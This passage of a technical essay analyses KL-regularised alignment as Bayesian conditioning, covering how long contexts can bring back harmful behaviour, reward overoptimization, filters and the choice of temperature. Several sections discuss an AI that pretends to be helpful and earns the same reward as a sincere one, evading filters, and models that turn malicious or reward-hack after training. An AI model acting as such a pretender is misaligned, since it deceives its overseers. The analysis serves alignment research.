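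π*(harmful)/π*(good) = [ε/(1 − ε)]·exp(−Δ/β).

The exponential is positive for every finite Δ and positive β. If ε = 1% and Δ/β = 10, the odds of a harmful answer are about 1 in 2.2 million. Doubling Δ/β to 20 makes them 1 in 48 billion. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls such training "support-preserving" because the trained model can still write anything the pretrained model could.

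Conditioning leaves some probability on every response the pretrained model could give, which is good inference. Someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never recover from being wrong about it, and reward models are often wrong. If a reward model marks down a correct answer to a nurse's question about overdoses, the posterior can still give that answer, but for the same reason it can also still produce threats.

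### Context as evidence for the harmful mode

One in 2.2 million is the probability for one particular prompt. A language model also updates on whatever text it has just read, and this can undo the effect of the reward. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analysed this with a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and rates a model by the average score of the sentences it writes. It then treats the model as a mixture:

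P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. The idea is plausible for a model that learned from many sources, some polite and some abusive. Once the model has read a context c, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of the ill-behaved component:

[w/(1 − w)]·[P₋(c)/P₊(c)].

The main assumption is that the two components can be distinguished by the text they produce. In text typical of P₋, the log-probability of each new sentence must be higher under P₋ than under P₊ by at least d nats on average, however much text came before. (Wolf and colleagues write β for this number, which is unrelated to the temperature.) They also assume that P₋ behaves badly in every context, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.

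The theorem follows from the fact that w is fixed while the evidence keeps growing. For any w above zero and any small tolerance t, some context brings the model's average score below γ + t, and it needs no more than

[log(1/w) + log(1/t) + log 4]/d

sentences. A behaviour with any probability at all can therefore become the model's usual behaviour.

For example, if ε = 1% and Δ/β = 10 for the harmful mode above, its log odds start at −14.6. If each sentence of context adds half a nat, the log odds reach zero after about 30 sentences.

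| Sentences of context | Harmful share, reference model | Harmful share, posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 10 | 60% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 1% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 60% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

The reward only delays the posterior, which follows the same path as the reference model 20 sentences later. Doubling Δ/β would make harm 22,000 times rarer at the start but would lengthen the delay by only another 20 sentences.

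Other defences cause similar delays. Wolf and colleagues prove that if a developer draws n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the sufficient length grows by log(n)/d, which is 14 sentences for n = 1,000 in this example. A fixed opening text that sets a good example adds a delay roughly proportional to its length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence for P₊, so bringing out the bad behaviour takes more text than in a single prompt.

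### How far the assumptions hold

Treating the model as a mixture requires very few assumptions, since we can split any distribution into two parts in this way. The argument depends mostly on d, and the figure of half a nat per sentence is invented. Wolf and colleagues estimated d for Llama 2 13B chat, which had already been trained on human feedback. For agreeableness, they found about 20 nats per sentence, and the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences. However, nobody can extract the true ill-behaved component from a model, so they used a separately trained model in its place. Their estimate depends on how well that substitute resembles the real component.

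They also found that d was about five times smaller for the pretrained model, and they conjecture that human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring back. An exact posterior with the same penalty for every harmful answer wouldn't change d, because it keeps the relative probabilities within each mode. If the conjecture is right, either the reward treated some harmful answers differently from others or training didn't reach the exact posterior.

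A constant d is probably too pessimistic for long contexts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's log odds are a prior plus evidence from the examples in its context. They gave a model increasing numbers of examples of a personality trait it rarely shows by default, and measured how often its answers matched the trait. Their formula predicted the probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, but only because it let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. If the first sentence provides half a nat of evidence and the total grows with the square root of the number of sentences, reaching even odds takes about 850 sentences instead of 30. Wolf and colleagues show that their theorem still holds when the evidence per sentence shrinks as a power law,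 though the required length grows. Limiting the context length could then be a real safeguard. Bigelow and colleagues picked traits that models learn within 128 examples, so other behaviours may take longer.

The theorem assumes that P₋ behaves badly in every context, and this is the assumption that matters most for the posterior. The posterior applies the reward to each prompt separately, including prompts with a long context. Suppose that no context can push the reference model's harmful share above 99%, since even a villain in a story sometimes behaves well. If the reward still penalises harm by Δ/β = 10, the posterior odds of harm can't exceed 99·e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.45%, however long the context. The trained model then has no component that always behaves badly, so the theorem doesn't apply.

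This protection requires a reward model that detects the harm wherever it occurs. If the reward model doesn't detect it in an unfamiliar kind of context, Δ is zero there and the posterior behaves exactly like the reference model. If each sentence shifted the log odds by half a nat, the odds would be even after about nine sentences.

Real training covers only some contexts, so whether the penalty carries over to the rest is an empirical question. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the context still brought the behaviour back. The mixture model predicts this result, which counts against the idea that the penalty would cap the harm at a low level,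 at least for Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues also report that curves with no Bayesian justification fitted the data about equally well, so they don't claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

In small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also damaged the models' ability to produce the unwanted patterns. An exact posterior with a uniform penalty would have left that ability intact, so departing from it in this way is better for someone who wants the behaviour gone.

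### Two AIs that earn the same reward

In all of these cases the reward at least opposed the harmful mode, but Hubinger and colleagues describe one in which it might not. If developers train a predictive model with a reward for helpfulness, they may get a model that predicts what "a very helpful AI" would write, or one that predicts what an AI pretending to be helpful would write. Both score well, so the developers can't tell from the reward alone which one they have.

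If the pretender earns the same reward as the sincere alternative, it keeps its prior odds, like the exploit in the coding task. If it scores slightly higher, perhaps because it flatters the people who rate its answers, a low temperature favours it. At a temperature of β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 raises the pretender's probability from 1% in the prior to 99.6% in the posterior.

The prior probability of such a character is hard to measure, but it is unlikely to be zero. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from Claude Opus 4, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When the model's private reasoning began with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was "making paperclips" and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful reply. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that any part of Claude's training encouraged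 this goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The example shows that the pretrained model's stories about AI are still available after training. It doesn't show how often the character appears unprompted, because the opening words already mentioned a secret goal.

Marks and colleagues see training as an update over characters. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and each later training example favours the ones who would have responded that way. They use this to explain why training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. Someone who adds security holes to code unasked is more likely to be malicious. When the prompt asked for insecure code, the same training did not have this effect, because writing it was a sign of following instructions.

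This update differs from the one that defines π*, under which a reward for insecure code would change only the answers to coding prompts. An update over characters uses evidence from one prompt to change the answers to others, which can help as well as harm. If honest answers are on average 0.01 nats more probable under the helpful character than under the pretender, 1,000 examples add up to 10 nats, which makes the pretender 22,000 times less likely relative to the helpful character. But neither kind of update lowers the relative probability of a pretender that behaves identically to the helpful character in every training example.

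Developers can sometimes choose examples that do separate the characters. Marks and colleagues consider a model that must keep its instructions confidential. It could falsely deny knowing them or decline to reveal them. Both replies would earn the same reward if only confidentiality were rewarded, but the researchers expect training on the denial to favour a character who is willing to lie.

When the reward can't distinguish between the characters, developers can still change the prior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. If we roughly read those scores as prior shares, the odds of misbehaviour fell by a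 factor of eight, or 2.1 nats. That would be a useful reduction for a mode the reward can't detect, since nothing else was reducing it. But in the earlier example, where each sentence of context shifts the log odds towards misbehaviour by half a nat, about four sentences would cancel it.

All of this assumes that the character explains the behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and discuss the possibility that the network has its own aims and only acts out the helpful character. Selecting a better character wouldn't fix that. They also note that some meaningless strings of text can change how a model behaves. They suspect these strings exploit defects in the network. If so, we can learn little about the posterior from such failures.

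### Filtering out the harm

The most direct reply is that harmful behaviour stays possible only because the penalty on it is finite, and a hard filter acts like an infinite penalty. Anything the filter detects gets probability zero, whatever its prior probability and however much the context favours it. Filtering also changes the model very little, since removing a mode with 1% of the reference model's probability adds only about 0.01 nats of KL divergence. If the filter checks every answer before a user sees it, its effect doesn't depend on how well training generalised.

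The guarantee covers only detected harm. If a filter misses a fraction m of harmful answers and blocks no good ones, it multiplies the odds of harm by m, the same effect as a finite penalty of Δ/β = log(1/m). A filter that catches 99% of harmful answers is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 4.6 nats. Context can also weaken this protection by making the kinds of harm that the filter misses more likely.

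Dutt and colleagues tested simple filters on a range of current models. Each filter sampled several answers and was meant to pick a safe one. Sampling more answers lowered the rate of harmful output until it levelled off above zero, which they take as evidence of a "harm floor". This evidence is weak because they identified harm by keywords. Such a measure can count a refusal as harmful because it names the danger, and can miss harmful advice in ordinary words, so the keyword count could have a floor when real harm does not, or the reverse.

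*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that filters that screen prompts before the model reads them will miss some harmful ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can respond harmfully to prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones, because the model has a key to the hidden meaning and the filter doesn't. The proof constructs a worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary models contain such keys, but it rules out a general guarantee for a filter that can't decode everything the model can.

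Filters also fail when no single answer is harmful. An AI that is only pretending to be helpful writes helpful answers for as long as it pretends, and a perfect filter should pass all of them. Filtering therefore leaves the pretender at its prior odds.

The filter's other drawback is false alarms. If harm occurs once in 2.2 million answers and the filter wrongly blocks one good answer in 1,000, it blocks about 2,200 good answers for each harmful one. That may be worth it to block instructions that could kill people, but probably not to block mild rudeness.

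### When rare is rare enough

For mild rudeness, one bad answer in 2.2 million is acceptable without any filter. A service that gives a million answers a day would produce a rude one about every two days, and at a billion a day there would be about 460. Few people would reject a model for that. The same rate would be unacceptable for a harm that is disastrous even once, because at a million answers a day there is a 37% chance each day that it happens at least once.

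Ordinary testing may not reveal which rate a model has. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Each model first answered each request once, always outputting its most probable next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling.

| | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
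|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models, and another model judged their answers. With so many draws, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, that alone would produce a figure like Olmo's. The higher figures are harder to explain this way, and they are consistent with safety training having made harmful answers rare without removing them.

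A few prompts can also be dangerous even when the average probability of a harmful answer is low. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to bring out a behaviour, and that a service with billions of prompts will receive worse ones than a test with a thousand. They found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts help a developer decide whether a risk is small enough, provided that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send.

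That condition fails when someone is trying to get the harmful answer. They can ask repeatedly, so a chance of one in 10,000 becomes a 63% chance over 10,000 attempts. They can also choose the context, and in the example above 30 sentences raised the probability from one in 2.2 million to 60%. A very small probability therefore protects poorly against people who want the harm to happen, though it is a good defence against accidents that do limited damage.

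## Choosing the temperature: one number, many different targets

The figure of one threat in 2.2 million answers came from assuming that Δ/β = 10. With the same reference model and the same reward, doubling β would raise the rate to about one in 15,000. Both models are exact posteriors, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer either.

### Counting the same evidence again

The posterior depends on the reward and the temperature only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer who gives a passing program 2 points instead of 1 changes the target without having learned anything new about programs. In the exact posterior, the reward scale and the temperature are a single design choice, although Fan lists them as separate ones.

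Repeating the update also lowers the temperature. Suppose a developer takes the posterior as a new reference model and conditions it on the same reward again. Apart from the normalising constant, the result is

π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(r(y)/β) = π0(y)·exp(2r(y)/β),

which is the posterior at β/2. After n rounds it is the posterior at β/n. In the coding task, where the reference model passes 10% of the time, one round at β = 1 gives a pass rate of 23%, two rounds give 45%, five give 94% and ten give 99.96%.

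In ordinary Bayesian inference, counting the same evidence ten times is a mistake because we know how much it is worth when counted once. A doctor who reads the same test result ten times shouldn't be more confident than after reading it once. For most rewards, nobody knows how much the evidence is worth when counted once, so nobody can say whether the model at β = 0.1 has counted it correctly or ten times over.

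Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, used the repetition rule to describe a real training run. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, to choose the next step in two simple tasks, one with eight safety tests to choose from and the other with twelve stages of a physics problem. Training ran for eight rounds with a penalty of 0.375, and the current model became the new reference between rounds. Eight perfect rounds would have produced the posterior at a temperature of 0.375/8, or about 0.05. They estimated that the trained models corresponded to temperatures of 0.14 and 0.16, about three times as high, so eight real rounds had roughly the effect of two or three perfect ones.

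"The posterior" is therefore a family of models, one for each value of β. A very high β gives the reference model, and as β approaches 0, the posterior becomes the reference model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians met this problem before language models made it common. They sometimes want to update beliefs about a quantity, such as the median income of a population, without assuming a full model of how incomes arise. They can choose a loss, here the distance between a guess θ and each observed income, and compute

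new belief in θ ∝ prior belief in θ · exp(−η · total loss of θ).

This is a Gibbs posterior. Its learning rate η, which is unrelated to the training setting of the same name, plays the role of 1/β. Switching incomes from dollars to cents makes every loss a hundred times larger, which changes the Gibbs posterior even though the guess with the smallest total loss stays the same.

Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, explain that the data carry no direct information about η, so a statistician can't put a prior on it and update as usual. They also note that any positive η gives a coherent way to update beliefs.

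The standard coherence argument comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They require that updating on two observations together give the same result as updating on one and then the other. From this they prove that the penalty for leaving the prior must be a KL divergence, which leads to the exponential formula. This is a good reason to use the formula if one wants to update beliefs from a loss. The argument does not determine how much weight the loss should get relative to the prior. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose that weight, such as deciding how many observations the prior is worth, but do not recommend any one of them.

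Martin and Syring tune the learning rate η so that 95% credible regions, which hold 95% of the posterior's probability, contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. On one problem in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a method like theirs hit the 95% target, while SafeBayes tended to choose too large a rate, which made the regions too narrow. How to choose η is still an open question. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that one recently proposed test can't distinguish between learning rates at all in a standard linear model, and *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) adds another selection rule.

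These methods are hard to apply to language models because most of them need a true value as a target, such as a population's median income, and a request for a short story has no single correct response. For questions that do have right answers, a developer could choose β so that answers the model gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time, though the β that achieves this for history questions may not do so for chemistry.

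The choice also matters more for language models. In the statistical problem, the total loss grows with every observation, so with enough data the posterior concentrates around the right value at any positive η. A language model's output has only one reward. Collecting more human judgements makes that reward more accurate but doesn't add terms to the exponent, so the influence of β doesn't shrink.

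### Do Bradley-Terry rewards have a natural unit?

One reply is that rewards learned from comparisons can't be rescaled at will. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 73% of people prefer answer a to answer b, their rewards differ by 1. Doubling the rewards would wrongly predict that 88% prefer a. The reward then has a definite unit, and β = 1 looks like the natural temperature, since the posterior multiplies the odds of a over b by exactly the odds that a person prefers a. (It is also the value at which a uniform reference model reproduces people's preferences.)

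This settles the scale of the reward but leaves open how far one unit of reward should move the model. Bissiri and colleagues point out that a single known Bayes factor, the factor by which some observation should change the odds between two hypotheses, would fix the weight everywhere. On questions of fact, a labeller's vote can supply such a factor. But if ten independent votes justify β = 0.1, a hundred justify β = 0.01, so we would still have to decide how many votes the reward represents.

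The unit also depends on how consistent the labellers are. Suppose careful labellers prefer a clear answer to a muddled one 90% of the time, which makes the reward gap 2.2. If half the labels came from people clicking at random, the clear answer would win only 70% of the time and the gap would be 0.85. At the same β, the posterior would then favour the clear answer much less, even though the answers haven't changed. Consistency also doesn't measure importance. If 99% of people prefer the version of an answer without a typo, and 99% prefer the version without a dangerous dose, both gaps are 4.6.

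A checker's reward of 0 or 1 doesn't have this unit. Another solution is to change the loss. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) constructs a loss for which a learning rate of 1 is the natural default, and notes that most Gibbs posteriors have no such default.

### Choosing a pass rate instead

When the reward is yes or no, the temperature has an equivalent that is much easier to interpret. Let A be the reference model's pass rate and μ the posterior's. Conditioning multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β), so taking logarithms gives

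1/β = logit(μ) − logit(A), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Dymetman recommends thinking in terms of μ, because "95% of outputs should pass" means the same thing for every model, while a value of β does not. For A = 10% and μ = 95%, the formula gives β ≈ 0.19. The table shows the pass rate at that temperature for other prompts, and the temperature each would need to reach 95%.

| Reference model's pass rate | Posterior's pass rate at β = 0.19 | β needed for 95% | KL divergence at 95% |
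|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15% | 0.10 | 6.4 nats |
| 1% | 63% | 0.13 | 4.2 nats |
| 10% | 95% | 0.19 | 2.0 nats |
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.34 | 0.5 nats |

Training normally uses one β for thousands of prompts, so at β = 0.19 the exact solution sets a near-perfect target on easy prompts and a target of 15% on the hardest row. Hardly anyone would choose those targets deliberately. Comparing two reference models at the same β has a similar problem, because the stronger model also gets a higher target.

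Setting μ for each prompt would avoid this, but the developer has to estimate A first. Dymetman suggests running the checker on a batch of the reference model's outputs. That is easy when A is 10%, but when A is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no passing outputs, and the formula then gives no usable temperature. The developer also has to avoid setting μ below A, which would make the required β negative and train the model to fail more often.

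Someone still has to choose μ. If the checker never makes a mistake, the obvious choice is 100%. As β goes to 0, the posterior converges to the filtered model, and Dymetman strengthens the earlier proof of this by showing that KL(filtered model‖posterior) also goes to zero. This is the best case for the Bayesian reading, because "the output passed" is an ordinary event and conditioning on it requires no temperature.

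If the checker makes mistakes, a 100% target is less clearly right. On a given prompt, lowering β doesn't increase the share of accepted answers that are cheats, but it eliminates correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects. With graded rewards, only the top-scoring outputs remain as β approaches zero, and there may be very few of them. A target for the average reward still determines exactly one β, though the simple formula no longer applies.

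### Why a low temperature can narrow the trained model

The filtered model may be the most attractive target on paper, but it is hard to train towards. Dymetman explains why by comparing two imperfect models. For any two models, the difference in the training objective is

(difference in pass rate) − β·(difference in KL divergence from the reference model).

At a low enough β, the model with the higher pass rate scores higher on the objective, however much variety it has lost. One of Dymetman's examples has five possible outputs, three of which pass. The filtered model gives the three passing outputs 20%, 44% and 36%. Model 1 keeps those proportions and passes 93% of the time. Model 2 passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. Their pass rates differ by 0.05 and their divergences by about 0.78 nats, so Model 2 scores higher once β is below about 0.064.

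The filtered model would beat both at a low enough β, so the preference for Model 2 matters only if the network can't represent the filtered model or something very close to it. Dymetman argues that it usually can't. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single passing output, since it only has to make one token likely at each step. But it has to get the probabilities right wherever the passing outputs branch to match the filtered model.

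Dymetman's experiment with 27 three-token sequences shows how the collapse develops. The restricted model sees only the previous token, but it can guarantee that the first and last tokens match by repeating one token throughout. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1 it settled on just one of them. The collapse comes from the network's poor approximation of the target, not from the target itself, so a developer who raises β to preserve variety in such a case is compensating for the network's limits.

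Dymetman also shows that the same restricted model could have come much closer to the filtered model. About 67% of the trained model's probability would have to move to match the filtered model, compared with only 37% for the best restricted model found. But a closer match can mean a lower pass rate. The restricted model that minimises KL(filtered model‖π) passes only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model. Someone who needed a valid sequence might reasonably prefer the narrow model that nearly always produces one.

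### How developers set β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. Exact solutions couldn't differ like this, since each β has only one posterior. Because of this variation, they sometimes adjusted β to hold the divergence at a fixed value. After each update, β rises by up to 2% if the model is too far from the reference and falls by up to 2% if it is too close.

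Adapting β during training can go wrong. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), an adaptive β started at 0.05, but the reward began to fall partway through training. The model had moved so far from the reference that the penalty outweighed the reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each pair of answers and reports better results on chatbot benchmarks. With β varying between pairs, training no longer targets any single member of the family of posteriors.

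Developers who use a fixed β choose widely different values. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04 as an example of common practice with automatic checkers, and uses β = 1 only as a stress test. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses values from 0.05 to 1 in some experiments and 0.005 in others. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 common.

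With rewards of 0 and 1, the lower values are so small that the exact posterior hardly depends on which one a developer picks. At β = 0.04, conditioning multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If the reference model solves a prompt once in a million attempts, the pass rate under the posterior would be above 99.99%. Lowering β to 0.001 would make no visible difference. Real training runs fall far short of that rate on hard prompts, so at these values β probably affects the course of training more than its ideal endpoint.

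Common recipes also change the scale of the reward during training. Some subtract the average from each prompt's rewards, then divide by their standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the model passes half the time and about 0.1 on one it passes 1% of the time. If the penalty stays the same, the effective temperature is half of the stated β on the first prompt and about a tenth of it on the second. In the small models of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, runs with both this division and a penalty at β = 1 needed about as many successful batches as runs with neither, as expected if the division largely cancels the penalty.

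### When the code penalises something else

The published β may not be the temperature in the formula for π*. Nobody can compute the KL divergence of a large model exactly, so training programs estimate it from sampled outputs. Shah and colleagues studied two common estimates. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's. The first estimate, K1, adds up −log ρ over the tokens, and the second, K3, adds up ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both are correct on average, but this doesn't guarantee that they give the correct gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model to improve the objective.

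The result depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from each output's reward or adds it to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and differentiates it directly. Shah and colleagues worked out all four combinations and trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Estimate and position | What the penalty does on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
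| K1 in the reward | Gives the correct gradient | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing, as if β were 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Gives a wrong gradient | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Penalises KL(π0‖π) for each token | Stable |

In the second row, differentiating K1 leaves only the gradient of log π(y), because the reference model's probabilities don't change during training. Averaged over the model's own outputs, that gradient is always zero, since the probabilities must sum to one and any rise is balanced by falls elsewhere. Raising β from 0.05 to 1 would therefore only add noise to the gradient.

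The reversed divergence in the last row matters most in practice, because GRPO, one of the most popular algorithms for training reasoning models, uses it. Reversing the divergence changes the optimum. Consider a single-token answer with rewards of 0 and 1 and a reference pass rate of 10%. At β = 0.04, the posterior would fail about once in 8 billion attempts, while the optimum under the reversed divergence would fail 3.6% of the time. The same reported β = 0.04 may therefore correspond to very different target models in two papers.

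Shah and colleagues found that the correct version also worked better. At β = 0.05, a Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward outscored one trained with K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. These results support implementing the intended penalty correctly, but they don't show which β to choose. In these experiments, lower values did better.

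### Resetting the reference or dropping the penalty

Some developers reset the reference model to the current model at intervals during training. If every stage reached its optimum, these resets would have the same effect as lowering β, by the repetition rule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which resets also led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model don't change the reward much and where the reward model was more accurate. The formula for the posterior doesn't capture this benefit, because it depends only on the final probabilities and not on how training reached them.

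Others drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two recent model families, as examples of this for tasks with rule-based rewards, and say the reasons are that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that argue the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

Without a penalty, the scale of the reward no longer affects which models are optimal. But with a yes-or-no reward, every model that always passes is optimal, so the result depends on the starting model, the algorithm and when the developer stops the run. The developer no longer has to choose β, but these other choices are harder to analyse.

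A tiny penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to the target. Shah and colleagues tested a faster form of training in which the model that generates answers lags behind the model being updated. Training became unstable without a penalty. It remained stable with β = 0.005 and either of the two stable versions in the table, even though the exact posterior at that temperature is practically the filtered model when the reward is 0 or 1.

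Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the KL penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a language model judge. They replace it with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flat regions, and report better results than with the KL penalty across several tasks. Their theory doesn't rule out regions that are flat but wrong.

Having one free number to choose is a fairly small problem, since every member of the family reaches its average reward with the smallest possible divergence from the reference model. Developers can choose among the members by training at several temperatures, having people judge the outputs, and keeping the best. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes the statistical version, which picks the learning rate that scores best on held-out data. Developers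 can also tie the KL budget to the amount of preference data. These methods are sensible, but the case for the chosen model then rests on the quality of its outputs, because Bayes' rule justifies the other members equally well.

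## Measured quality that rises and then falls as the KL budget grows

As a developer lowers the temperature β, people often judge the outputs to be better at first and then worse, while the reward model's scores keep rising. Raising the KL budget has the same effect, since each binding budget corresponds to a temperature. Posteriors beyond the peak are the wrong targets, even though they are exact solutions too.

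### The first measured curves

Measuring this rise and fall with human judges is expensive because it takes many comparisons at every KL budget. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

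They used both reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 draws correspond to about 5.9 nats and 60,000 draws to about 10. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d).

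In these curves, α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements, and this β is unrelated to the temperature. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the gold reward peaked at 3 nats, the gain would be gone at 12 nats. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain disappears at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

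Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected, because the posterior has the highest proxy reward for its divergence. But the gold reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping the run early. The researchers warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

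Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and two similar direct preference methods. The reinforcement learning curve above also fitted their models' win rates well.

### Why more optimisation can lower the true reward

For the exact posterior, a short calculation shows when the true reward starts to fall. Differentiating its average with respect to 1/β gives

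d E[true reward] / d(1/β) = Cov(true reward, proxy reward),

where the covariance is over the posterior's own outputs. With a useful reward model, higher scores go with better outputs at first, so the covariance is positive. But lowering β changes which outputs the posterior produces. The true reward falls once higher scores go with worse outputs among those that remain.

For example, suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are poor, with true and proxy rewards of 0, and 9% are good, with true and proxy rewards of 1. The other 1% are odd answers with a proxy reward of 2. One in ten of these odd answers has a true reward of 2 and the rest have a true reward of 0, so their average true reward is 0.2.

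| | KL from the reference model | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 nats | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Posterior at β = 1 | 0.12 nats | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Posterior at β = 0.4 | 1.67 nats | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| Posterior at β = 0.25 | 3.67 nats | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| Posterior at β = 0.1 | 4.60 nats | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Whether quality eventually falls depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. (Noise with more extreme values can behave differently.) They therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as the odd answers in this example.

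*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, both for best-of-n and for posteriors of this form. A developer who knew the true rewards of some sample outputs could then find the peak easily, and the paper gives an algorithm for this. But the theorem can't hold as generally as stated. Suppose answers come in four grades with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. The second grade is rarer than the first by a factor of e², the third rarer than the second by e⁴, and the fourth rarer than the third by e⁶. As β falls, the posterior's true reward rises from 0.12 to 0.58 at β = 1/3, drops to 0.42 at β = 0.2 and then climbs towards 1. A single peak is common in experiments, but a developer who sees quality drop can't be certain that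 the best point has passed.

### The posterior computed on sampled answers

Reinforcement learning can fail to reach the posterior, so the training process could account for some of the shape of its quality curves. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) avoided this problem by computing the posterior directly on a large pool of answers. Their gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from the gold model.

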